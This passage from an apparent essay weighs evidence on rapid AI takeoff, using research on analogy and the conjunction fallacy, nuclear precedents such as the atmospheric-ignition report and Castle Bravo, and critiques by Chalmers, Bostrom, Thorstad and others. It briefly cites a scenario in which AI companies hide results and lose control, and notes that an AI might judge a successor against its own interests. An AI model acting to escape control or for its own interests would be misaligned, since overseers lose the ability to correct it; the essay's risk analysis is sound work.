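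Stories with similar characters reminded the students of the original 78% of the time, and stories with a similar plot only 44%. But when the students then rated how well conclusions from one story would apply to the other, pairs with the same plot scored 4.40 out of 5 and pairs with similar characters 2.80. So the students could recognise a good analogy when they had both stories in front of them, but the analogies they recalled were mostly bad. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, concluded from later work that surface similarities cause most such remindings.

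Expertise helps somewhat at the second stage. Gentner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which expert mathematicians, like novices, often thought of superficially similar problems at first, but rejected them more quickly than novices did.

Of the comparisons people make with AI, the evolution of humans from apes has the most obvious surface similarity, because it also involves intelligence. The chain reaction has almost no surface similarity, but its causal structure is closer to a self-improving loop. Based on these results, the ape comparison should come to mind more easily, but people who compare the two analogies should find the chain reaction more convincing. They could still be wrong, because the students rated stories whose plots they knew in full, whereas nobody knows the full causal structure of AI research.

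### Detailed scenarios

Adding a detail to a prediction can't make it more probable, because whenever the detailed prediction comes true, the simpler one does too. People often judge the detailed version more probable anyway, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described it in 1983, asked 147 students to estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave a higher figure for the second question.

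They also tested forecasters, at a congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, more than three times as high.

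Yudkowsky's essay *Burdensome Details* uses this experiment to warn that futurists can make a long chain of unsupported claims believable by telling it as a story. The warning applies to stories about rapid takeoff, including the month-by-month scenario *AI 2027*. A plausible account of how AI companies automate research, hide the results and lose control may seem more likely than the bare claim that takeoff will be rapid, even though the account has to be less likely.

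Critics of the conjunction experiments argue that people may not read the questions as the experimenters intended. For instance, someone who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" might take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. This objection is weaker against the forecasting test, because each forecaster saw only one version.

The two groups' averages can't both be right, and we can't tell from the experiment which was further from the truth. The story of an invasion may have made the forecasters who read it too confident, or those who saw only the outcome may have failed to think of ways it could come about. Someone who dismisses rapid takeoff because they can't think of a route to it may be making the second mistake.

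Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but that they were a misleading way to estimate its probability. They also pointed out that people overrate the probability of a sequence of likely steps compared with that of an outcome that can occur in many individually unlikely ways. An AI takeoff scenario may fail at any of its steps, but its failure would rule out only one route to takeoff.

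### Two biases and one estimate

Growth bias makes an intelligence explosion seem too unlikely, while a vivid scenario can make it seem too likely. A believer who says that people underestimate exponential growth and a sceptic who replies that the believer was swayed by a vivid scenario may therefore both be right.

Suppose someone intuitively estimates a 5% chance of rapid takeoff. If growth bias has cut the estimate to a fifth of what it should be and a vivid story has tripled it, the corrected figure is about 8%. If growth bias has cut it to a third and the story has multiplied it by five, the corrected figure is 3%. The experiments give no reason to prefer either pair of numbers. None of them tested arguments about AI takeoff, and it appears that no experiment from 2025 or 2026 has either.

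It is safer to treat gut feelings about growth and analogies as weak evidence and replace them, as far as possible, with something one can check. Growth is easy to calculate once the rate is known, which avoids the bias in intuitive estimates, but checking an analogy takes a procedure.

### Structured analogies

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested a procedure in which experts list past cases that resemble the one being forecast, rate how similar each is, and match each past result to a possible outcome of the new case. Someone else then derives the forecast from their answers, so the experts can't simply state the conclusion they had in mind.

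The test used eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and two nations preparing for war. The researchers disguised the conflicts or chose obscure ones so that participants wouldn't recognise them. For each conflict, experts chose among three to six possible decisions. Guessing would have been right 28% of the time.

Experts who used their own judgement were right 32% of the time. Green and Armstrong's companion paper, *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2004), reports that students were right 29% of the time, and that experts with five or more years' experience in managing conflicts did slightly worse than those with less. Green and Armstrong found that experts who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Accuracy reached 60% among those who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest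 one.

The 60% figure may overstate how much the procedure helps, because those experts weren't a random group. People who have lived through a very similar dispute may forecast better with any method. The improvement from 32% to 46% is better evidence for the procedure, though more than half of the forecasts were still wrong.

A later test came a little closer to technological forecasting. In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis, Karami and colleagues asked 55 people with some relevant knowledge to predict how far a disguised European space mission would achieve its goals. Forecasts made with a looser version of structured analogies were more accurate than unaided judgement, and those from groups that pooled their analogies were more accurate still. Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration, so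 the value of collaborating is unclear.

The procedure applies only partly to takeoff. Pay disputes and space missions can be compared with many similar cases that have finished, but no AI system has yet gone through a complete takeoff. So nobody has the direct experience that went with the 60% hit rate, and nobody can check how well the method predicts events of this kind. Its accuracy on conflicts is weak evidence of how accurate it would be on takeoff.

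Having to list several cases could still correct the problem that Gentner and colleagues found, since it makes people less likely to stop at the first one they remember. Someone who starts with the chain reaction would also have to consider the steady progress of science. But suppose an expert rates science 6 out of 10 for similarity to AI research and the chain reaction 5, and the forecast follows the most similar case. The forecast would be steady progress, but raising the chain reaction's rating by two points would change it to an explosion.

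## Nuclear cases in which a runaway process was judged in advance

Nuclear physicists have several times had to judge a runaway process before anyone had started it. We know what they forecast, why, and what happened, whereas we cannot yet check a forecast of AI takeoff against an outcome.

### Energy from the atom

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that the energy from breaking down atoms was "a very poor kind of thing". He said anyone who expected a source of power from it was "talking moonshine", according to the next day's *Times*, as quoted by Today in Science History. A wire report in New Zealand's Evening Star, *MARSH OF SCIENCE* (1933), gave a blunter version, in which experiments had already proved such hopes to be moonshine.

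The experiments had shown only that Rutherford was right about one method, which was splitting nuclei by firing protons at them. Protons and nuclei both carry a positive charge, so they repel each other and very few protons hit. The hits released energy, but the accelerator used far more, and no hit caused another.

Leo Szilard, a physicist in London, read about the speech and soon thought of another method. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction could spread by itself. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934, but he didn't know of any such element. He suspected beryllium and later indium, and was wrong about both. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, to say it was no longer worth maintaining.

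That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported the experiment that revealed nuclear fission in uranium. The news, along with Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch's explanation, overshadowed a physics conference in Washington early in 1939 (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Szilard hurriedly withdrew his letter.

Rutherford and Szilard could have agreed about every experiment done by 1933. Rutherford was judging the reactions he knew, while Szilard was describing what would follow if some reaction started by one neutron released more than one. Neither knew whether such a reaction existed. For five years no evidence supported the idea, and a careful observer in 1937 could reasonably have thought it unlikely. Szilard's success is a good reason not to call something impossible just because the known methods fail, but a much weaker reason to believe the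 next person who describes a runaway process without having found its key ingredient.

The discovery of fission left open whether a chain reaction was possible, because nobody yet knew whether fission released neutrons. Szilard later recalled that Fermi called neutron release a remote possibility and, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if it means we may die of it. By the spring of 1939, teams in Paris and New York had measured roughly two to three and a half neutrons per fission.

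The remaining question was how many of those neutrons would cause another fission. Fermi answered it by measuring piles too small to run away and calculating k for a very large pile built the same way. In 1941 the result was about 0.87. By the summer of 1942, purer materials and a better arrangement had raised it to about 1.007, so months before the Chicago pile ran, he had good reason to expect it to work. In Germany, Walther Bothe knew the same physics but measured impure graphite and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. His mistake helped turn the German project away from graphite, which Fermi used.

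Predictions about the bomb depended just as much on measurements. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) traces how the Los Alamos scientists' figures for the critical mass, the amount of material needed for a runaway reaction, changed between 1943 and 1945 as their data improved.

### Setting fire to the air

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse. Energy from the fusion would heat more air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to discuss this with Arthur Compton, who led the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. Compton later recalled that they had agreed that further experiments were needed.

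Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, judged the danger of igniting the atmosphere very low. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Emil Konopinski had demonstrated by the time of the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945, that ignition could not happen. Fermi still took joking bets, hours before the test, on whether it would destroy the world.

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in 1946 in a classified report, LA-602. For a reaction to spread, each newly heated region of air has to gain more energy from fusion than it loses. The main loss is radiation. Electrons in very hot air give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The three physicists calculated the rates of gain and loss at each temperature and called the loss divided by the gain the "safety factor". The reaction dies out as long as this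 factor stays above 1.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" deliberately assumed the worst. It supposed that nuclei fused whenever they met with enough energy, and that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the yield of the most dangerous likely reaction. Even so, the air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature. The safety factor, the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, was in the thousands at the lower temperatures considered and fell to about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees.

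No bomb could have brought the air anywhere near the temperature at which the margin was only 1.6. The report's figures imply that heating a large enough ball of air to that temperature would have taken about a hundred million times the energy of the Trinity bomb. Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air around a bomb at about a million degrees, compared with twenty million at the centre of an ordinary star. He wrote that the comparable reactions take millions of years even in stars.

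Bethe also explained that he trusted the calculation because experiments had repeatedly confirmed the theory behind it, and the nuclei in the heated air would have less energy than those physicists routinely studied in the laboratory. The main danger was an unknown resonance, an energy at which nuclei react unusually readily. He found that even the strongest possible resonance would leave the reaction many powers of ten short of sustaining itself. He treated the stars as a second, weaker check, because estimates of their temperatures also depended on theory.

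The 1946 report itself ended less confidently, calling for more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure the reactions, without telling the experimenters why, and nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than the report had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb without igniting the atmosphere. Weaver and Wood (1979), in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*, calculated that igniting the oceans would require water with twenty times as much deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb 400,000 times as powerful as the Soviet one.

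### "Three in a million"

In a 1959 magazine article based on an interview with Compton, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton would not have proceeded if the chances of destroying the world had proved to be more than about three in a million, and that calculation "proved the figures slightly less". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. Many people believe that the physicists calculated a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and went ahead anyway, and Buck's article is the source of that figure.

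Compton said he would accept a risk of at most three in a million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, looked for a calculation behind the claim that the actual risk was slightly lower and found none. The 1946 report contains no probability and no basis for deriving one. When Kent asked Bethe about the number through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and called it far too large. Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account, so he probably did say something like what Buck reported.

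Later writers changed both the meaning and the size of the original figure, three in a million. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley cited it as the calculated risk of ignition, and Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gave the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe had once been more guarded, telling a Senate committee, according to Time, that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

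Bethe's "impossible" fairly describes the physics, but before the test there was also some chance that the physicists had made a mistake. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. Nobody quantified that chance, though philosophers have since proposed a formula to calculate it.

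### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States conducted Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons.

Castle Bravo's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. As Wellerstein (2014) explains in *Castle Bravo at 60*, the designers assumed that only one would react. The other also broke up when fast neutrons hit it, which produced more fuel for fusion. The designers had the right general theory and had already exploded one large hydrogen device, but they left out an important reaction.

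Wiescher and Langanke note that the 1946 report on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere also left out a reaction, in which the bomb's neutrons turn some of the air's nitrogen into radioactive carbon. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the share of that carbon in the air. The omission didn't undermine the report's conclusion, because this reaction uses up neutrons and can't sustain itself. An error as large as Bravo's, a factor of more than two, would have eliminated the safety factor of 1.6 but made almost no difference to a hundred-million-fold shortage of energy.

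Bravo's yield also surprised the people in charge less than is often claimed. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, found that the designers had calculated an upper limit at the request of the test's scientific staff and thought the yield could reach 15 megatons. The organisers used the maximum yield to plan how to protect people and the most probable yield to plan how to protect equipment. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had kept aircraft far enough away to allow for an even larger explosion, which may have saved lives.

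The planners had bounded the size of the explosion far better than they had bounded where the debris would go. The yield stayed within their limit, but fallout reached inhabited islands and exposed about 665 people to too much radiation. Wellerstein partly blames a change in the wind. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that the forecast was about ten degrees off, well within normal error, and that the islands would have been contaminated even at the predicted yield.

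### Runaways that did not come

People remember these cases because they were dramatic. If no element had released spare neutrons, Rutherford's remark would have seemed ordinary and few people would have heard of Szilard's patent. Five weeks after Bravo, another test in the same series, Koon, yielded about a ninth of the megaton its designers expected. Koon is much less famous than Bravo, so anyone reasoning from famous cases will conclude that nuclear calculations tend to underestimate the energy released.

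In 1999, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, would create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would absorb nearby nuclei and grow until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think that such a thing could not exist. They also pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. The collider started up in 2000, and no runaway followed.

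Kent accepts that the theoretical case was strong but criticises how the physicists used the Moon and similar evidence. One group calculated that the chance of catastrophe over ten years was below 2 in 100 million, and said this made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Over that time, the same bound would allow about a 63% chance of destruction. Because it was only an upper bound, the true risk could have been far smaller, or zero. But a bound has to be low enough for the stakes, and with about six billion people alive, this one still allowed an expected 120 deaths over the ten years.

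Counting such cases wouldn't reliably show how often fears of this kind prove correct. People forget fears that quietly came to nothing, and nobody would be left to record a runaway process that destroyed the world.

### Applying this to takeoff

Calculations made before a test were most reliable when physicists knew the governing law and could put a limit on the worst case. The ignition calculation met both conditions. Bravo's designers knew the law but missed some of the reactions, and the upper limit protected the aircrews from that mistake.

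AI takeoff doesn't meet the first condition, because nobody has a tested law for how research progress responds when AI does more of the research. Bethe could extrapolate down to energies lower than those in the laboratory, but takeoff forecasters have to extrapolate up to systems more capable than any that exist. They also have nothing comparable to the stars to check their forecasts against.

The AI case meets the second condition only in part. The number of chips a company owns limits how many AI researchers it can run at once, and the time needed to train a model limits how quickly it can test some ideas. But limiting the number of researchers doesn't limit what they discover. Physics also limits computing, but that limit is far too high to rule out a dangerous takeoff.

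The 1946 report assumed dangerous values for the uncertain quantities and still found that the fire would go out. For AI, the same method gives an explosion if we assume that each advance makes the next one easier to find, but the process dies out if we assume that advances get steeply harder to find. We don't know enough to exclude either assumption, so the calculation can't exclude either outcome.

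The safety margins in the ignition report and in the estimate for the AI loop are similar in size but rest on different assumptions. The physicists calculated their factor of 1.6 using worst-case assumptions, at a temperature no bomb could produce. Cunningham and colleagues estimated 9% for the AI loop, which is below the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration by a factor of about 1.7. That estimate is a best guess about present conditions, and they think the gap is shrinking.

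Fermi's small piles are a more useful precedent. He measured how close they were to the threshold while they were still below it, and AI companies can try to do the same. He could trust his figures for a larger pile because he knew how the multiplication factor k depended on size, but nobody yet knows the corresponding rule for AI. Bethe wanted a fresh analysis before each test of an improved bomb, however safe the earlier tests had been. Kent advised agreeing on an acceptable level of risk well before the experiment, and including experts with no stake in whether it goes ahead.

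## Philosophers' analysis of the argument step by step

Nobody has a tested law for how better AI affects AI research, so philosophers have instead tried to spell out what someone must believe to accept the argument for an intelligence explosion, and to assess how good the reasons for each belief are.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion, all on the condition that no "defeater", such as a war or a ban, gets in the way:

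1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So the world will have AI++ before too long.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument without expecting a rapid takeoff, since one lasting fifty years would fit it. To support a faster takeoff, Chalmers adds that AI+ will probably run on hardware much faster than the brain. He describes an extreme case in which computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers run on the computers they design, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The first takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. He accepts that physics rules out the literal version of this case.

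Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it faster. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because of the selection effect that also weakens the comparison with apes.

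The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, since doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is extendible only up to a point, because even a perfect copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But if people reach human-level AI by machine learning, they can probably improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

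The third premise is Good's argument. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some factor, and every system can build a successor that improves on it by at least that factor. At a factor of 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. The argument requires a premise missing from Good's version, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. It only needs to hold for one type of system, and only until that type reaches superintelligence.

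Chalmers also showed that the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. It works with any ability, plausibly including programming, if having more of it helps a system build successors that have even more. But people mostly care about an explosion in other abilities, such as doing science or waging war, so those would have to improve along with programming. An AI could become a vastly better programmer without becoming much better at diplomacy.

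### Defeaters and diminishing returns

Chalmers defined a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People might not want to build such machines, or might ban them, and an AI might decide that creating a successor was against its own interests. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely. He deliberately kept the definition narrow, because if anything that prevented superintelligence counted as a defeater, his conclusion that superintelligence will come unless there are defeaters would be trivially true.

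Diminishing returns would make the third premise false, so they are not a defeater in this sense. AI could then level off well short of superintelligence, like the machines in the earlier example whose gains halved each time. Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but answered it briefly. He thinks small differences in design ability lead to large differences in what people design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person would have designed "nothing of importance".

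By 2012 Chalmers thought that whether an explosion would happen might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on it. He also repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, which defines a superteacher as one who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". The parody has the same form as Good's argument, yet hardly anyone would believe it, probably because the capacity of pupils' brains limits what any teacher can achieve. Finding out whether AI design has a similar limit requires evidence about AI beyond the form of the argument.

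### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom split the problem into two parts with a formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit. The formula separates how much a more intelligent AI contributes to research from how hard the next improvement is.

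If an AI contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is roughly exponential. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system ten times as intelligent is ten times as easy to improve. Suppose human developers contribute one unit of effort, the AI contributes another, and recalcitrance starts at 1, so the rate of improvement is 2. When the AI is ten times as intelligent, total effort is 11 and recalcitrance is 0.1, so the rate is 110. If recalcitrance had instead risen tenfold, the rate would be 1.1, lower than at the start.

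In Bostrom's model, as the philosopher David Thorstad describes it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Most of this speed comes from the assumption that recalcitrance falls, so Bostrom needs good evidence for that assumption.

### Thorstad's five grounds

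Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He rejects what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the idea that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow, that this growth will accelerate over a sustained period, and that it will continue until machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human control humanity's future. He emphasises "sustained" because many quantities grow explosively only for a while. For example, a model published in 1960 projected an infinite world population by 2026, but growth slowed, and the population is now a little over eight billion.

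His hypothesis is stronger than the claim that takeoff will be rapid. An AI that became twenty times as capable as the best human researchers in two years and then levelled off would have taken off rapidly but would not fit his definition. A sound objection to the singularity hypothesis can therefore still leave rapid takeoff quite likely.

Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, which concerns the burden of proof. His other four reasons are about how growth works.

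The second is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because it comes from the problem rather than from whoever is working on it.

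But the number of transistors kept doubling throughout that period, because the industry put in the extra effort. Rising difficulty slows progress only if effort fails to keep up, and in a feedback loop effort rises too. Suppose each doubling of AI software's efficiency takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, but also lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so progress accelerates even though ideas get harder to find. If each doubling took three times as much work as the last, it would take one and a half times as long, and progress would slow. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. That corresponds to the first case, and if the estimate is right, Moore's law is a poor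 guide to how AI software will progress.

Thorstad's third ground is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the rest doesn't speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. He expects at least one part of AI research to be hard to speed up, such as building factories or generating energy. He concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion. That is true in the sense that a fixed cap on speed ends acceleration, but under a tenfold cap AI would still make ten years' progress every year. The cap could also rise. If researchers reduced the slow part from a tenth of the process to a hundredth, the cap would go from ten to a hundred.

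The fourth ground, physical constraints, is the only one that shows growth must eventually stop. Thorstad points out that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that packing more of them together makes chips overheat. But we can't tell from these constraints at what level of ability growth would stop. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had come close to the upper limit of intelligence. Ord notes that growth may level off only after many orders of magnitude, in which case a model of explosive growth could be accurate for most of the rise. Limits on transistors also have little bearing on a software intelligence explosion, which would be driven by better algorithms, data and training methods on a fixed stock of chips.

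The fifth ground is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

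This reason is weaker than it looks, because whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, and a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A program that gained 400 points every decade would be improving linearly by its rating, but its odds against the original version would grow about tenfold each decade. Chalmers had already warned that the same argument can succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it. For takeoff, the relevant measure is how much research an AI can do, which Elo ratings don't measure.

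Part of the fifth ground is also out of date. Thorstad wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure showing consistent exponential improvement. In 2025, METR reported that the length of the software tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take people, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This is the sort of measure he asked for, but it doesn't show that ability rises in proportion to computing, because computing also grew exponentially over those years.

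### Why Thorstad rejects Chalmers's and Bostrom's arguments

Thorstad makes two objections to Chalmers's use of Turing. The example comes from a single, very early point in the history of computing, before anybody had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that the proportionality thesis holds through many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also infers intelligence from design ability without arguing that they go together. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

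Both objections are right. Chalmers needs the thesis only over a limited range, but one case can't support it even over 49 generations. The objections leave the thesis without support, but they don't show that it is false.

Bostrom offers more detail, giving five reasons to expect low recalcitrance, and Thorstad examines each. Three describe ordinary improvements: people might simplify the first brain emulation, train AI on more text, or run it on better hardware. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no reason to think they would add up to superintelligence. The other two are that a single software insight might be enough, and that an AI might apply its general reasoning to itself once it became good enough at reasoning. Thorstad thinks these merely restate the hope of an explosion.

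Bostrom bases his case for falling recalcitrance on history. He supposes that AI systems had doubled in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, which would mean improvement was getting easier. Thorstad replies that capacity isn't intelligence and that effort was far from constant, as the eighteenfold rise in chip research shows. This is Thorstad's most damaging criticism, because the speed of Bostrom's explosion depends on that assumption. Progress could still accelerate, though, as it did in the earlier software example even though every improvement was harder than the last. Thorstad was also too quick to dismiss better training data, which, by Patel and Han's comparison, has since contributed more to progress than better model designs.

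### Must every method run out?

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012) argued in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* that Chalmers's third premise fails, because a series of ever-smaller improvements approaches a limit and no method of improvement extends indefinitely. In a separate report, *Theorem (informal statement)*, he claimed that Chalmers's extendible methods can't exist unless P = NP. P = NP would mean that whenever a computer can quickly check a solution to a problem, it can also quickly find one. Almost all computer scientists think this is false. For instance, a computer can easily check that a proposed delivery route visits sixty towns in under a thousand miles, but finding such a route may take an enormous search.

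Muehlhauser and Salamon replied that McDermott's standard was far too strict. His formal version requires each improved program to quickly solve every problem in a very hard class, up to a size that grows with each step. An intelligence explosion requires only that a program improve until it vastly outperforms humans, and it could do that while failing at many of those problems. Humans outperform chimpanzees without solving those problems either. Muehlhauser later wrote that McDermott had agreed with this rebuttal.

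Chalmers gave a different answer. He said that he needs an extendible method only to get from AI to AI+, that a small extension is enough for this, and that more intelligent systems would then come up with new methods. He also pointed out that his argument defines each step as at least as large as the first, so a series of shrinking steps doesn't fit it. But McDermott can still doubt that AI systems will be able to take steps of the size Chalmers defines, which brings the dispute back to the proportionality thesis.

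### Chollet and Yudkowsky on linear science

Chollet's 2017 argument that science progresses linearly despite exponentially growing effort drew on a model from his blog post *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet 2012). In the model, a field has 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 points of effort each, and choose the remaining discoveries that give the most impact for that effort. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

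Chollet concluded that impact falls exponentially, so linear progress takes exponentially growing resources. But an exponential fall would reduce impact by the same proportion each time, and in his model the first drop is 61% and the second 21%. The model therefore shows diminishing returns, but not the exponential kind his conclusion requires. He chose random numbers because he had no data, and told readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog". In a second model, an AI that makes discoveries about AI slows to a standstill, though Chollet accepts that its progress could look exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make.

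Yudkowsky answered Chollet's 2017 essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He broadly agreed that scientific progress had recently been linear, but attributed this to human bureaucracy and human brains. Every new scientist has to learn the field from scratch, while an AI can copy what another AI knows. Chollet had also claimed that bottlenecks and diminishing returns prevent self-improving systems from growing exponentially in practice. Yudkowsky replied that world economic output has grown exponentially.

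Both men could be right, because they are measuring different things. Chollet estimated that computers had become a million times faster since 1960, while knowledge of computer science had become only a few times broader. Evidently, understanding can grow slowly while what machines can do grows exponentially. If each advance in understanding multiplies the amount of research AI can do, the loop supplies the exponentially growing resources that Chollet's model requires for linear progress. He accepts that progress could be faster than linear if resources grew fast enough.

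Yudkowsky's other main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. This refutes the general claim that no single system can outdo the accumulated work of a civilisation. But a computer can play millions of games of Go and score each one instantly, whereas some AI research requires slow experiments.

Chollet wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky disagreed, and guessed that making AI researchers think a thousand times faster might speed up progress fiftyfold, even if their computers ran no faster. By the same arithmetic as Thorstad's bottleneck, his guess implies that only about 2% of the work can't be sped up. Neither man gave evidence for a figure, and if the share were 20%, progress would be only about five times as fast.

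### Who has to prove what

Thorstad thinks defenders of the singularity hypothesis have to meet a heavy burden of proof because the hypothesis is "extraordinary", meaning that it has a low probability before we look at the evidence for it. If that starting probability is 1%, evidence that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false raises it to only about 9%. Raising it to 50% takes evidence about a hundred times as likely if the hypothesis is true. If the starting probability is 10%, the weaker evidence raises it to about 53%.

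A great deal therefore depends on our starting assumptions. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, answered a similar demand in 2021 by arguing that the present is already an extraordinary time. If the world economy kept growing at 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would need to produce more than today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth at that rate can't continue indefinitely, so he thinks we shouldn't treat a dramatic change this century as wildly improbable.

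Karnofsky's reply is effective against anyone who assumes that the future will resemble the past few decades. It gives less support to rapid takeoff, because growth could also end by slowing down, and a change at some point in 8,200 years needn't come soon. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is therefore reasonable for the hypothesis he examines, which requires growth over several orders of magnitude. The claim that AI research will become several times faster is much less extraordinary, and the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic is some evidence for it.

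Failing to meet a burden of proof doesn't make a claim false. Thorstad writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", but his grounds don't justify that much confidence. The burden also depends on what someone plans to do about the claim. Chalmers thinks that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having at least a hundred people think hard about it.

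### Multiplying the steps

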